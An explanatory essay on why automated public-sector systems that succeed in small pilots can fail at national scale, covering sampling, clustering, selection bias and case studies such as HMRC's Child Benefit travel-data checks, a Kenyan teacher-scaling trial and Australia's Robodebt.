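# Why AI systems that pass small pilots fail at national scale

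## What a pilot shows and what a national rollout assumes

A pilot is a limited live use of a system on real cases, which a public body runs to decide whether to use the system more widely. A rollout extends the system to all or most of the people it is meant for. Governments have piloted automated systems in benefits, education and child welfare, often on a few thousand cases, and have then extended some of them to millions of people. Some did worse after rollout than officials had expected from the pilot. The British tax authority, HMRC, matched Child Benefit claims against air travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. It confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, but only 38% in the first rollout, according to estimates in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

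That was data matching, in which software compares two sets of records and picks out the people whose entries conflict. Other systems apply a formula that officials wrote in advance, like the one England's exam regulator used for grades in 2020. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past cases. The doubt about scale applies to all three, wherever the rule came from. In each, software turns records about a person into a score or a selection, staff act on it, and officials infer from a small trial how the system will work at a larger scale. Even a matching rule that nobody has changed in ten years can be applied to people its designers did not consider. Machine learning adds one risk, because engineers may retrain a model on the results of its own selections.

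Governments differ on which automated systems their rules cover. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes rules-based systems and data matching as well as neural networks, if they replace or assist an official's judgement. In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo that binds federal agencies, excludes systems that run only on human-written rules. The same rules-based benefit check could therefore need an impact assessment under the Canadian directive but not under the American memo, although a wrong match would harm the claimant as much in either country.

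### From back-test to rollout

A cautious public body tests a system in stages before rolling it out. In the first stage, a back-test, analysts run the system on past cases whose outcomes they already know and count how often it would have been right. This affects no claimants and costs little, but it covers only past cases with recorded outcomes. The next stage is shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but its output affects no decisions. Analysts can then check whether the data arrive on time and whether this month's claims look like last year's. They still can't learn how caseworkers or claimants react, since neither group sees the output. They need a pilot for that, because it is the first stage in which the output can affect a real person's claim.

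The technical team mostly handles the early steps. In Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), a testing framework for British departments, testers finish with a written recommendation to deploy, deploy with conditions or rework. Governance boards and the senior responsible owner, the official who answers personally for the project, then make the decision. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the British government's digital office, also gives the senior responsible owner the decision to go live. Teams answer a separate question at each stage, starting with whether the idea is worth pursuing and ending with whether the service can run safely at scale even when the AI degrades or fails. (CDDO uses "pilot" for the exploratory first stage, and limited live use falls mainly under what it calls beta.) CDDO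 instructs teams, "do not collapse pilot results into live readiness".

In Canada, the approval a system needs depends on its likely impact on people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels of impact. The lower two need no special approval to operate, the third needs approval from the department's top official, and the fourth needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. In Britain, the law requires a pilot when departments share data to fight fraud. A cross-government board then reviews the case for wider use, according to the National Audit Office.

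Governments disagree about whether a pilot counts as a test or as production use. The Government of Canada counts a pilot as production once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so the department must publish its impact assessment before the pilot starts. The Executive Office of the President exempts pilots from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in and out where possible. Letting people opt in and out protects them, but it can weaken the pilot's evidence because people who volunteer for a new system may differ from people who later have no choice.

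None of this paperwork guarantees that anyone will make a decision. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists pilots drifting into live use without proper controls as one of the main pitfalls, and suggests that audit committees ask how the organisation will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign.

### Counting errors: an invented example

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims and a system flags 100 of them for further checking.

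| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that have the property the office is looking for, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are correctly flagged, here 40 in 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags, here 60 in 950, or 6.3%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. A false positive rate of 6.3% sounds like a small problem, but six in ten of the people who get a letter have done nothing wrong.

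Precision also depends on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *c* the share of incorrect claims that the system flags (40 of 50 here, or 80%), then

precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If the same software runs in a region where only 1% of claims are incorrect, and *c* and *f* stay the same, its precision drops from 40% to about 11%.

So far the example has assumed that the office knows which claims are incorrect. In practice it has labels, the recorded outcomes that engineers use to train a model and officials use to judge it, and a label may be wrong. Suppose ten of the 40 claims labelled incorrect came from people who were entitled to the money but never answered the office's letter, so the office closed their claims and recorded errors. Precision would be 40% according to the labels, but the true figure would be 30%. The office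 knows even less about the second row of the table, because nobody investigates the 900 claims without a flag. It can calculate precision, as labelled, from the flagged claims alone. To estimate the base rate, the false positive rate or the number of errors it missed, it would need something like a random audit, a full check of claims chosen by chance regardless of score.

### What counts as failure at scale

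Lower accuracy is the most obvious kind of failure, and the fall in precision from 40% to 11% would be an example. But a system can also fail people while staying just as accurate. At the table's rates, it would flag 500,000 of five million claims, 300,000 of them wrongly. An office that suspends payments while it checks them could perhaps clear 100 flags in a week and leave 60 innocent families short of money for a few days. With 500,000 flags and no matching increase in staff, the wait could run to months.

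A system may also fail to justify its cost. If a check costs £50 and each error it uncovers saves £200, the office breaks even at a precision of 25%. The system would save money at 40% and lose money at 11%. This calculation overstates the benefit if caseworkers would have found most of the errors without the system. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) therefore separates tests of what a system can do from evaluation of what difference it makes, and asks evaluators to describe exactly what they compare it with. The benefit of tools that save staff time is also uncertain. The National Audit Office observes that a few minutes saved on many separate tasks rarely free a usable block of time, and that such gains do not readily add up to large savings for the organisation.

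Nobody knows how often successful pilots lead to failures of any of these kinds. The well-known cases came to light because the systems failed, people complained, and an auditor, a court or a newspaper took an interest. Rollouts that work attract much less attention, so we can't tell from ten scandals whether there were twenty rollouts or two thousand.

There is little systematic evidence that might supply the missing total. According to the *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, evaluators had carried out few impact evaluations of AI in government by mid-2025. The more positive evidence has its own selection problem. The Government Digital Service (GDS) concludes in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that British departments can find worthwhile uses of AI and pilot them effectively. But GDS helped to run the programme, and a good pilot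 does not show that a service will work well nationally.

Other projects stall before they reach national scale. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two systems in a large public education system, one that estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs and one that looks for signs of learning difficulty in recordings of them reading aloud. Both were technically promising but stalled short of broad rollout over matters such as the legal terms for sharing pupils' data and the lack of a route for referring a child to qualified staff. A count of national failures or successes would miss them. Case studies can show how a promising pilot turns into a bad rollout, but not how often this happens.

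### The argument from pilot to nation

A trial has internal validity if the system caused the result that the evaluators measured. If overpayments fell in the pilot offices, they might have fallen anyway, so evaluators want to compare those offices with similar ones without the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), following a 2002 work by Shadish and colleagues, defines external validity as whether a causal relationship still holds when the people, the setting, the treatment or the outcome changes.

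Measuring an AI system's effect accurately in a pilot does not establish external validity, meaning that the effect will hold elsewhere. An office could randomly choose which claims go through the system and measure the effect accurately, but it would only have learned about one town in one spring. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) notes that external validity has historically taken second place in the social sciences and medicine, and that a growing body of evidence suggests this neglect has consequences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as information about one specific configuration.

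"It worked in the pilot, so it will work nationally" is a claim about external validity with its premises missing. Internal validity stands behind the word "worked". To get from there to the conclusion, an official also has to assume the following:

1. The pilot had enough cases, and its sites were typical.
2. The system that goes national is the same system that the public body piloted.
3. The national population is like the pilot's, and the system has the same information about it.
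4. The people whom the system assesses do not change their behaviour because of it.
5. Staff do the same job after rollout as they did in the pilot.
6. The system's outputs do not alter the data on which engineers later train it or officials later judge it.
7. Treating one person does not affect the outcome for another.

If all seven premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable, allowing for sampling error. The rollout may still succeed if one is false. For instance, staff might get better at using a system with practice, which would make premise 5 false but benefit the public. However, the official could no longer rely on the pilot's figure, and how much that matters depends on the size and direction of the change.

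Existing rules already address some of these assumptions. The Government of Canada treats an existing system as new after certain modifications, including a change in its client population. The Executive Office of the President defines a "significant modification" to include a change in the conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading, even if the software is unchanged.

A representative sample is a common remedy for weak external validity, and it helps with premises 1 and 3. It helps much less with the last four, because the rollout itself can make them false. Claimants have little reason to study a check that reaches one family in five hundred, but much more once it reaches every family. A caseworker who can read each file carefully with three flags a week in a pilot may not be able to with sixty. And one person's flag hardly delays anyone else's claim in a small pilot, but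 in a national queue each flag lengthens the wait for everyone behind it.

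## Too few cases and hand-picked sites

Premise 1 is that the pilot had enough cases and that its sites were typical. A pilot of 2,000 claims is large enough for many purposes, but it is far too small to reliably detect a harm that affects one claimant in several thousand. In a national system, that harm can affect hundreds of people.

### Harms too rare for the pilot

Suppose a matching system confuses people who share a name and a date of birth, and so wrongly stops the payments of one claimant in 5,000. Write *p* for the probability of this harm in any one case. The chance that a single case escapes it is 1 − *p*. If cases are independent, so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the next, the chance that all *n* cases in a pilot escape is

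(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 in 5,000 and *n* at 2,000, this comes to about 67%. About two in three pilots of this size would end without a case, and officials could truthfully report that the system had not wrongly stopped anyone's payments. A rollout to a million claimants would wrongly stop payments to about 200 of them.

For a 95% chance of at least one instance, the chance of none has to be 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*, or 15,000 cases here. A pilot that big would include three such claimants on average, and staff in three different offices might each mistake theirs for a clerical error.

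| Claimants harmed | Chance that 2,000 cases include none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one | People harmed in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | practically zero | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 67% | about 15,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 96% | about 150,000 | 20 |

The same algebra in reverse gives the rule of three: if none of *n* cases shows a harm, you can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations. In published series where no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. For the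 benefits office, 2,000 cases without a harm are compatible with a rate of 1 in 667, or 1,500 people in a million.

That figure is an upper bound, so it would be a mistake to plan around it as a forecast. A department that rejected every system with an alarming upper bound would reject nearly everything it piloted. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend using all the information available. If another agency has run the same matching rule on millions of records, its error rate is probably a better guide than 3/*n* from a small pilot.

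The formula covers all harms that occur, but officials can count only those that somebody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero harm how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Some claimants whose payments stop by mistake will give up instead of appealing. If staff hear about only half of these mistakes, a harm rate of 1 in 5,000 looks like 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the pilot's records contain none rises from 67% to 82%.

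This problem is worse for developers of language models, who may test a model on a few thousand queries and then let it answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it produced none in the test, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. A benefits office could do something similar by counting near misses, such as mistaken matches that a caseworker caught the day before the payment stopped. Near misses are probably more common than actual harm, so a small pilot is more likely to include some.

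### Ten offices are not 2,000 separate cases

All of this assumed that the cases were independent. But a department that wants 2,000 claims for a pilot will probably take 200 from each of perhaps ten offices rather than draw them individually from the whole country. Claims from the same office resemble one another because they pass through the same staff and record system, and many of the claimants work for the same few employers.

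Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between offices and not within them. At 0, knowing the office tells you nothing about the claim. At 1, every claim in an office has the same outcome. With *m* cases per office, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would yield the same margin of error. If *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect for ten offices of 200 cases is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 2,000 cases are equivalent to about 183 independent ones.

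An intra-cluster correlation of 0.05 is on the high side for a doctor's surgery and unremarkable for a classroom. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) gives a median of 0.010 across 1,039 measures from 31 studies, though a quarter of the values were above 0.032 and the highest was 0.84. In education, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A benefits department would have to measure its own correlation. Even at 0.01, the ten offices would provide only about as much information as 670 independent cases.

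Taking more claims from the same ten offices adds little information. At a *ρ* of 0.05, their claims can never provide more information than 200 independent ones would (ten divided by 0.05), no matter how many thousands the offices process. Spreading the original 2,000 claims across a hundred offices, 20 in each, would raise the equivalent number of independent claims from 183 to about 1,026. But the department would then have to train staff and connect software in a hundred places for a system it might abandon.

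Analysts who ignore clustering may also report statistical significance where none exists, as Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004) warn in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* In a benefits pilot, officials might credit the software with a difference that arose because one office was better run than another.

Pilot results are least certain for small groups. Suppose 5% of claimants in the pilot, or 100 people, speak little English. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, so finding no harm among those 100 people rules out only harm rates above 3%. If the system flags ten of them and four of the flags are correct, precision for the group is 40%, the same as in the earlier invented example. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the office can't tell whether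 the system serves these people far worse or far better than everyone else.

The problem won't show up in the overall figure either. If the system flags 200 of the 2,000 claims, and precision is 40% for most people but only 10% for the group, the pilot's overall precision falls from 40% to 38.5%, and nobody would investigate so small a drop. The problem is worse if all 100 people live near one office. With *ρ* at 0.05, they would count as about 17 independent cases, and no analysis could separate the effect of belonging to the group from that of living in that town. The group can also be a whole region, as claimants in Northern Ireland were in the HMRC case.

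### Pilots chosen because they passed

Departments extend the systems that did well in pilots, and in a small pilot some systems do well by luck. The pilot scores of the chosen systems therefore tend to overstate their true quality, an effect known as the winner's curse. If a department extended every system it piloted, it would be disappointed about as often as it was pleasantly surprised, because chance errors can go either way.

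Suppose 40 towns each pilot a different fraud-detection system, and all 40 systems have a true precision of 30%. If each town checks 100 flags and the ministry funds every system that reaches at least 35%, about one in six will pass by chance alone. The measured precision of those six or seven systems will average about 37%, then fall back to 30% after rollout. An auditor would then look for a cause of the drop, even though nothing went wrong between pilot and rollout. If each town had checked 1,000 flags, only about one such system in 3,000 would have passed.

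The best evidence on how much this matters in government comes from nudges, light-touch changes such as a simpler letter or a reminder, which involve no AI. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 randomised trials run by two American "nudge units", covering more than 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals, covering about 505,000. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. The 126 trials were all those the units had run since 2015, except for trials that could not be compared, such as those with cash incentives. The journal trials came from two earlier reviews.

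In the journal trials, nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. The journal trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people receiving each nudge, against 10,006 in the nudge units.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to publication bias, which small samples made worse. They estimate that a trial with no significant result was only a tenth as likely to reach a journal as a trial with one. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. Academics more often approached people in person, for example, while the government units mostly sent emails, letters and postcards. (In the 2020 working paper they had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap, so the exact share depends on the model.)

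Their simulations separate the effects of luck and selection. If every result were published, nudges with the government units' true average of 1.4 points would also average 1.4 in trials as small as the academic ones. With the journals' preference for significant results, the same nudges appear to achieve 3.35 points in small trials and 2.43 in large ones. Small trials therefore inflate an average only when someone filters the results, and a department that extends only its successful pilots filters them in much the same way.

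The comparison has limits. Nobody ran the same nudge first in a small trial and then in a large one, so the drop from 8.7 to 1.4 does not measure what happens to a given programme when it grows. A nudge is also much simpler than a fraud model. But the bias comes from choosing among noisy results, and the arithmetic is the same for software as for postcards. DellaVigna and Linos could estimate the size of the bias because both units had kept a record of every trial, including the failures. A department that has records only of its successful pilots cannot make the same correction.

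People who run such programmes may already have a fair idea of their true effects. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, the median practitioner guessed 1.95 percentage points and the median academic guessed 4.0.

### Sites that say yes

A pilot with many cases and unfiltered results can still mislead because of where it took place. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested this on a programme in which the American company Opower mailed households a report comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and giving energy-saving tips. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had run the programme in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The report hardly changed from site to site, so changes in the programme can explain little of any difference in results, which makes this an unusually clean test of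 premise 1.

The first ten sites were spread around the country and had about 508,000 households in total. Their electricity use fell by 1.7% on average. Allcott used those households to predict the result at the 101 later sites, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. His two methods predicted savings of roughly 1.7% and 1.9%, but the later sites saved 1.26%. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

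This resulted from who joined first, not from chance in a small sample. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities had also started with their heaviest users, who had more to cut, and added other customers later. Two methods of statistical adjustment failed to correct the problem. One moved the prediction further from the truth, because the later sites had more homes with electric heating, and such homes had saved more at the early sites. The predictions for individual sites were unrelated to the actual results.

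In an even earlier experiment, researchers hung similar neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites. A national programme planned from the suburb's results would have fallen far short of expectations.

As Allcott points out, it makes sense for a utility that can serve only some customers to begin with those who will respond most. The same is true of a benefits department that asks for volunteers, or sends a new system first to offices with capable managers and tidy records. But results from these early groups are a poor forecast of results elsewhere. The same problem arose in medicine, where two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials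 found the operation effective, its use nearly doubled, though patients at hospitals outside the trials died at significantly higher rates.

Hand-picking sites can also make a pilot understate a programme's benefits. An organisation keen enough to test a new programme may already have several good ones, which leaves less for the new one to improve. A department might also choose its most troubled office because that office needs the help. Officials therefore can't correct a pilot's result by subtracting a standard percentage. They could choose sites at random, but sites can refuse. When evaluators of an American job-training programme approached 200 local sites, hoping for a random selection, only 16 eventually agreed to take part.

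Allcott found that randomised results from other sites still predicted a site's savings better than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself. The weaknesses of trials are therefore not a reason for departments to give up on them and study whatever national data they have.

### What a small pilot can still find

A defender of small pilots could fairly object that these criticisms apply the wrong standard. Few people run a pilot to measure a harm that affects one person in 5,000. They run it to find out whether the system works at all, and a small number of cases can tell them a lot about that. According to *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015), a pilot with 59 participants has a 95% chance of encountering a problem that affects one participant in 20. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson,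 2004) gives an example with only seven patients. Up to 31% of patients on a certain cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients in a row take an added protective treatment and keep their hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

In a benefits office, a pilot of 2,000 cases can reveal a data feed that arrives a week late, a letter that many claimants misread, a date field that the software reads in the wrong order, or a screen that caseworkers can't use. It can also reveal very poor precision. With 200 flags to check, an office could easily tell a system that is right 11% of the time from one that is right 40% of the time. In the earlier cost example, the first loses money and the second saves it. Finding any of these faults in 2,000 cases is much cheaper than finding it in two million.

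I would put one condition on the defence, and it comes from clustering.

A small pilot can reliably find a fault only if the fault is spread fairly evenly. Suppose one office in 20 keeps its records in an older format, and a fault affects every claim in those offices. The fault affects about 5% of claimants nationally, so a sample of 59 claimants drawn at random nationwide would very probably include at least one of them. A pilot in ten randomly chosen offices has a 60% chance of including none of the affected offices, however many claims it processes. If the department picked the ten offices for their modern records, the pilot is certain to miss the fault.

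## When the system rolled out is not the one piloted

Suppose a department has run a large pilot in offices it chose at random, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 is that the same system then goes national. This is easy to satisfy if "the system" means only the software, but whether a claimant keeps a payment depends on the whole process from the first record to the final decision. That process includes the data, the model or rule that selects cases, the staff who check them, the letters claimants must answer, and the appeal route. Changing any of these can alter who loses money, even if the code stays the same.

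Under this definition, every rollout differs from its pilot, even if the only changes are new staff or a corrected spelling mistake in a letter. The pilot's result is still useful, but it is evidence about a slightly different system, so officials need a reason to think the difference is harmless. When HMRC expanded its Child Benefit checks in 2025, it changed the data, the checks and the letters, and nobody with authority over the whole system asked for a reason to think those changes were harmless.

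### What HMRC changed

For the pilot, HMRC picked 200,000 parents at random from those claiming Child Benefit and gave their details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline records and identified 4,262 people who seemed to have spent at least 12 weeks outside the United Kingdom. Both departments knew the records were imperfect. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a parent who cancels at the last minute can appear to have left.

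Experienced staff therefore looked first at PAYE, the payroll tax system, for signs that the claimant still worked in Britain. This took judgement, since a company director or someone with a British pension can appear in payroll records while living abroad. The payroll check removed 527 people and other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, according to the National Audit Office.

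HMRC estimated that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 it cost, while the government usually expects at least £3. The pilot needed only 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC received funding for 180 new staff to expand this and related work.

In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials agreed at a workshop to make two changes for the rollout. One was to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, and the check was too complicated for the temporary staff it brought in instead. In the rollout, a parent with an obvious British job, whom HMRC would never have contacted in the pilot, lost the payment first and then had to prove residence.

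The other change was a longer form. HMRC had found in the pilot that it needed more information to confirm some claims under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. It replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one for everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. The number of questions rose from 14 to 73, and HMRC did not test the new version. Its earlier prediction of only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible parents may have been accurate for the pilot's form.

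In a third change, which HMRC had not planned, the Home Office's matches covered absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because about the same share of claimants matched as before. That was weak reassurance, since different claimants could be matched at the same rate. The longer window made parents more likely to come under suspicion for stays abroad that had ended before their child was born.

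HMRC did not need outside approval for any of this. The cross-government board that had approved the wider use of the data was responsible for the data sharing, not for what HMRC did with the matches, so HMRC did not tell it about the payroll check or the letter. HMRC also had no senior responsible owner for the scheme. A workshop had settled the process, but nobody had approved combining that process with the wider use of the data.

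Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. It wrongly took one family for emigrants when their child had suffered a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and brought back a simpler payroll check. By mid-November, it had restored 5,327 payments based on that check alone.

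### Why the success rate fell

The two stages are hard to compare because the payroll check came at a different point in each. These are the National Audit Office's counts as of April 2026. The last row is calculated from them.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible on other evidence | 1,411 | 8,829 |
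| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, as a share of decided claims left after the payroll check | 61% | 51% |

The pilot's 61% and 54% use the same 2,245 people but different totals. HMRC got 61% by dividing by the 3,656 enquiries it had opened, which excluded everyone the payroll check had already removed. In the rollout, the check came after enquiries were opened, so the total included such people. To make the two stages comparable, the auditors added them back to the pilot's total, which gives 54%. The last row excludes them from both stages.

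The rate fell on either basis, so the later timing of the check cannot explain the drop by itself, though it does explain much of the hardship. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) traced the wrongly stopped payments to the removal of the payroll check. Between the pilot and the rollout, enquiries grew about 6.5-fold, while the number of eligible parents who temporarily lost their payments grew tenfold, from 1,411 to at least 14,156.

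HMRC attributes the lower rate to a concession in October that let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also says its simpler payroll check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant. If these two changes fully explain the lower rate, the matching worked as well as in the pilot, and some ineligible parents kept their benefit. But the five-year window may also have brought in more parents who had left and returned. HMRC changed the data, the order of the checks, the form and the standard of proof within a few months, and nobody can now say how much each change contributed.

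The pilot's figure was less reliable than it looked. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply to its letter, so it labelled some people ineligible only because they had not replied. Civil Service World reported that the pilot had removed 2,600 people, but the auditors now count 2,245. The Detail reports that claimants later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal, which would account for the difference. Before those appeals, the pilot's success rate would have been about 71%.

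The rollout's figures changed even more. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that only 8% of the cases closed by December 2025 were ineligible (Marks, 2026). The share was 41% by February and 39% by late July. Eligible parents' cases had closed first, because HMRC could clear them quickly but had to wait for replies before ending a claim. The December figure therefore made the rollout look nearly worthless.

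One serious fault had been in the travel data all along. A parent in Northern Ireland can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the land border, leaving a record of their departure but not their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people there during the rollout, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* quotes HMRC official Jonathan Athow as saying that the number of cases may not have been enough to reveal the problem.

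That is only partly convincing. If Northern Ireland accounted for about 3.5% of enquiries in the pilot, as it did in the rollout, the pilot included about 127 enquiries there. That would be plenty to reveal a 90% error rate if someone looked at the region separately. However, the pilot's payroll check would have removed many parents with jobs before HMRC opened an enquiry, so the error rate among the rest may have looked much more ordinary. By protecting claimants from faults in the travel data, the check also kept those faults out of the pilot's results.

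The rollout still saved money. HMRC puts its gross savings at £60 million, more than the £28 million it had expected to spend over five years on this and some smaller schemes. It had hoped to save £128 million in the first year from 20,475 ineligible claims, but it found only about 9,500. Each saved roughly £6,300, almost exactly as planned, so the shortfall came from finding fewer claims. These figures include almost none of the eligible parents' losses. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

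HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a cap on numbers and the payroll check restored as the first step. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of which involved ineligible claimants. Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million that HMRC had forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer period for detecting absences, with a safeguard for parents whose time abroad came before their claim. If it makes that change, the latest success rate would again come from an earlier version of the scheme than the one in use.

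### The same contract from two employers

HMRC would have had to run the old and new versions side by side to find out what a single change did. Researchers in Kenya did this with a school programme. They varied who ran it, a part of the programme that many officials would not think to list.

In an earlier trial in western Kenya, a charity had given schools extra teachers on short contracts, and pupils' test scores had improved. The government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. Bold and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, built an experiment into this expansion by randomly dividing 192 schools into three groups. One group could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another could hire one on an identical contract through the education ministry, and the third received no extra teacher.

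In the charity's schools, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools, scores did not measurably change. Bold and colleagues point to delays in the ministry's programme and to opposition from the teachers' union, which wanted permanent jobs for contract staff. A teacher on a fixed-term government contract could reasonably hope it would become permanent, so the same contract wording created a weaker incentive than it did at the charity. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap.

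On paper, the ministry was extending a programme that had worked, and an official who compared the two contracts would have concluded that premise 2 was true. The experiment involved no software, and a teacher's job differs from a fraud investigator's in almost every way, but HMRC's 15 experienced investigators were in a position rather like World Vision's. A list of the software's features would not have included them either.

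### Robodebt

The Australian government removed human checks from a process that was already unsound. Its Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Services Australia, the agency that now administers these payments, says the scheme began with a pilot in early 2015 and continued in several versions under different names until late 2019. The 2015 version was manual, and an online version followed in 2016.

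All of them relied on income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for a longer period, often a year. Averaging spreads that total evenly, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These figures are invented, and the real rules are more complicated.) A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She reports this correctly and receives the full A$600 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, which brings her earnings for the year to A$26,000.

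Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. At that income her benefit would have been A$450 lower. The calculation therefore produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The same calculation would have been exactly right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But few people on benefits have earnings that steady. An expert report to the official inquiry, which its author summarises on Austaxpolicy, singles out people without standard full-time hours and students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

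Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, and they had long compared benefit claims with tax records. Robodebt changed who had to resolve a discrepancy. Previously, a compliance officer would look into it and could ask the employer for payroll records. In the online version, according to BTW Media, recipients had to enter their old pay details or get the records from former employers, and if they did not, the system could use the average. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 might need payslips from 2010.

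Moving that work to the public let the department handle far more cases. It had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 it was starting about 20,000 cases a week.

Robodebt is a less clear-cut failure of premise 2 than the HMRC rollout, because its central method was wrong from the start. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging as the government used it was neither accurate nor lawful. A faithful copy of the 2015 pilot would have had the same defect, and a bigger pilot might not have exposed it. If officials had judged the pilot by the debts it raised, every false debt that a recipient could not disprove would have counted as a success. Officials could have discovered the legal problem without a pilot by heeding government lawyers, who warned in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not fit the law.

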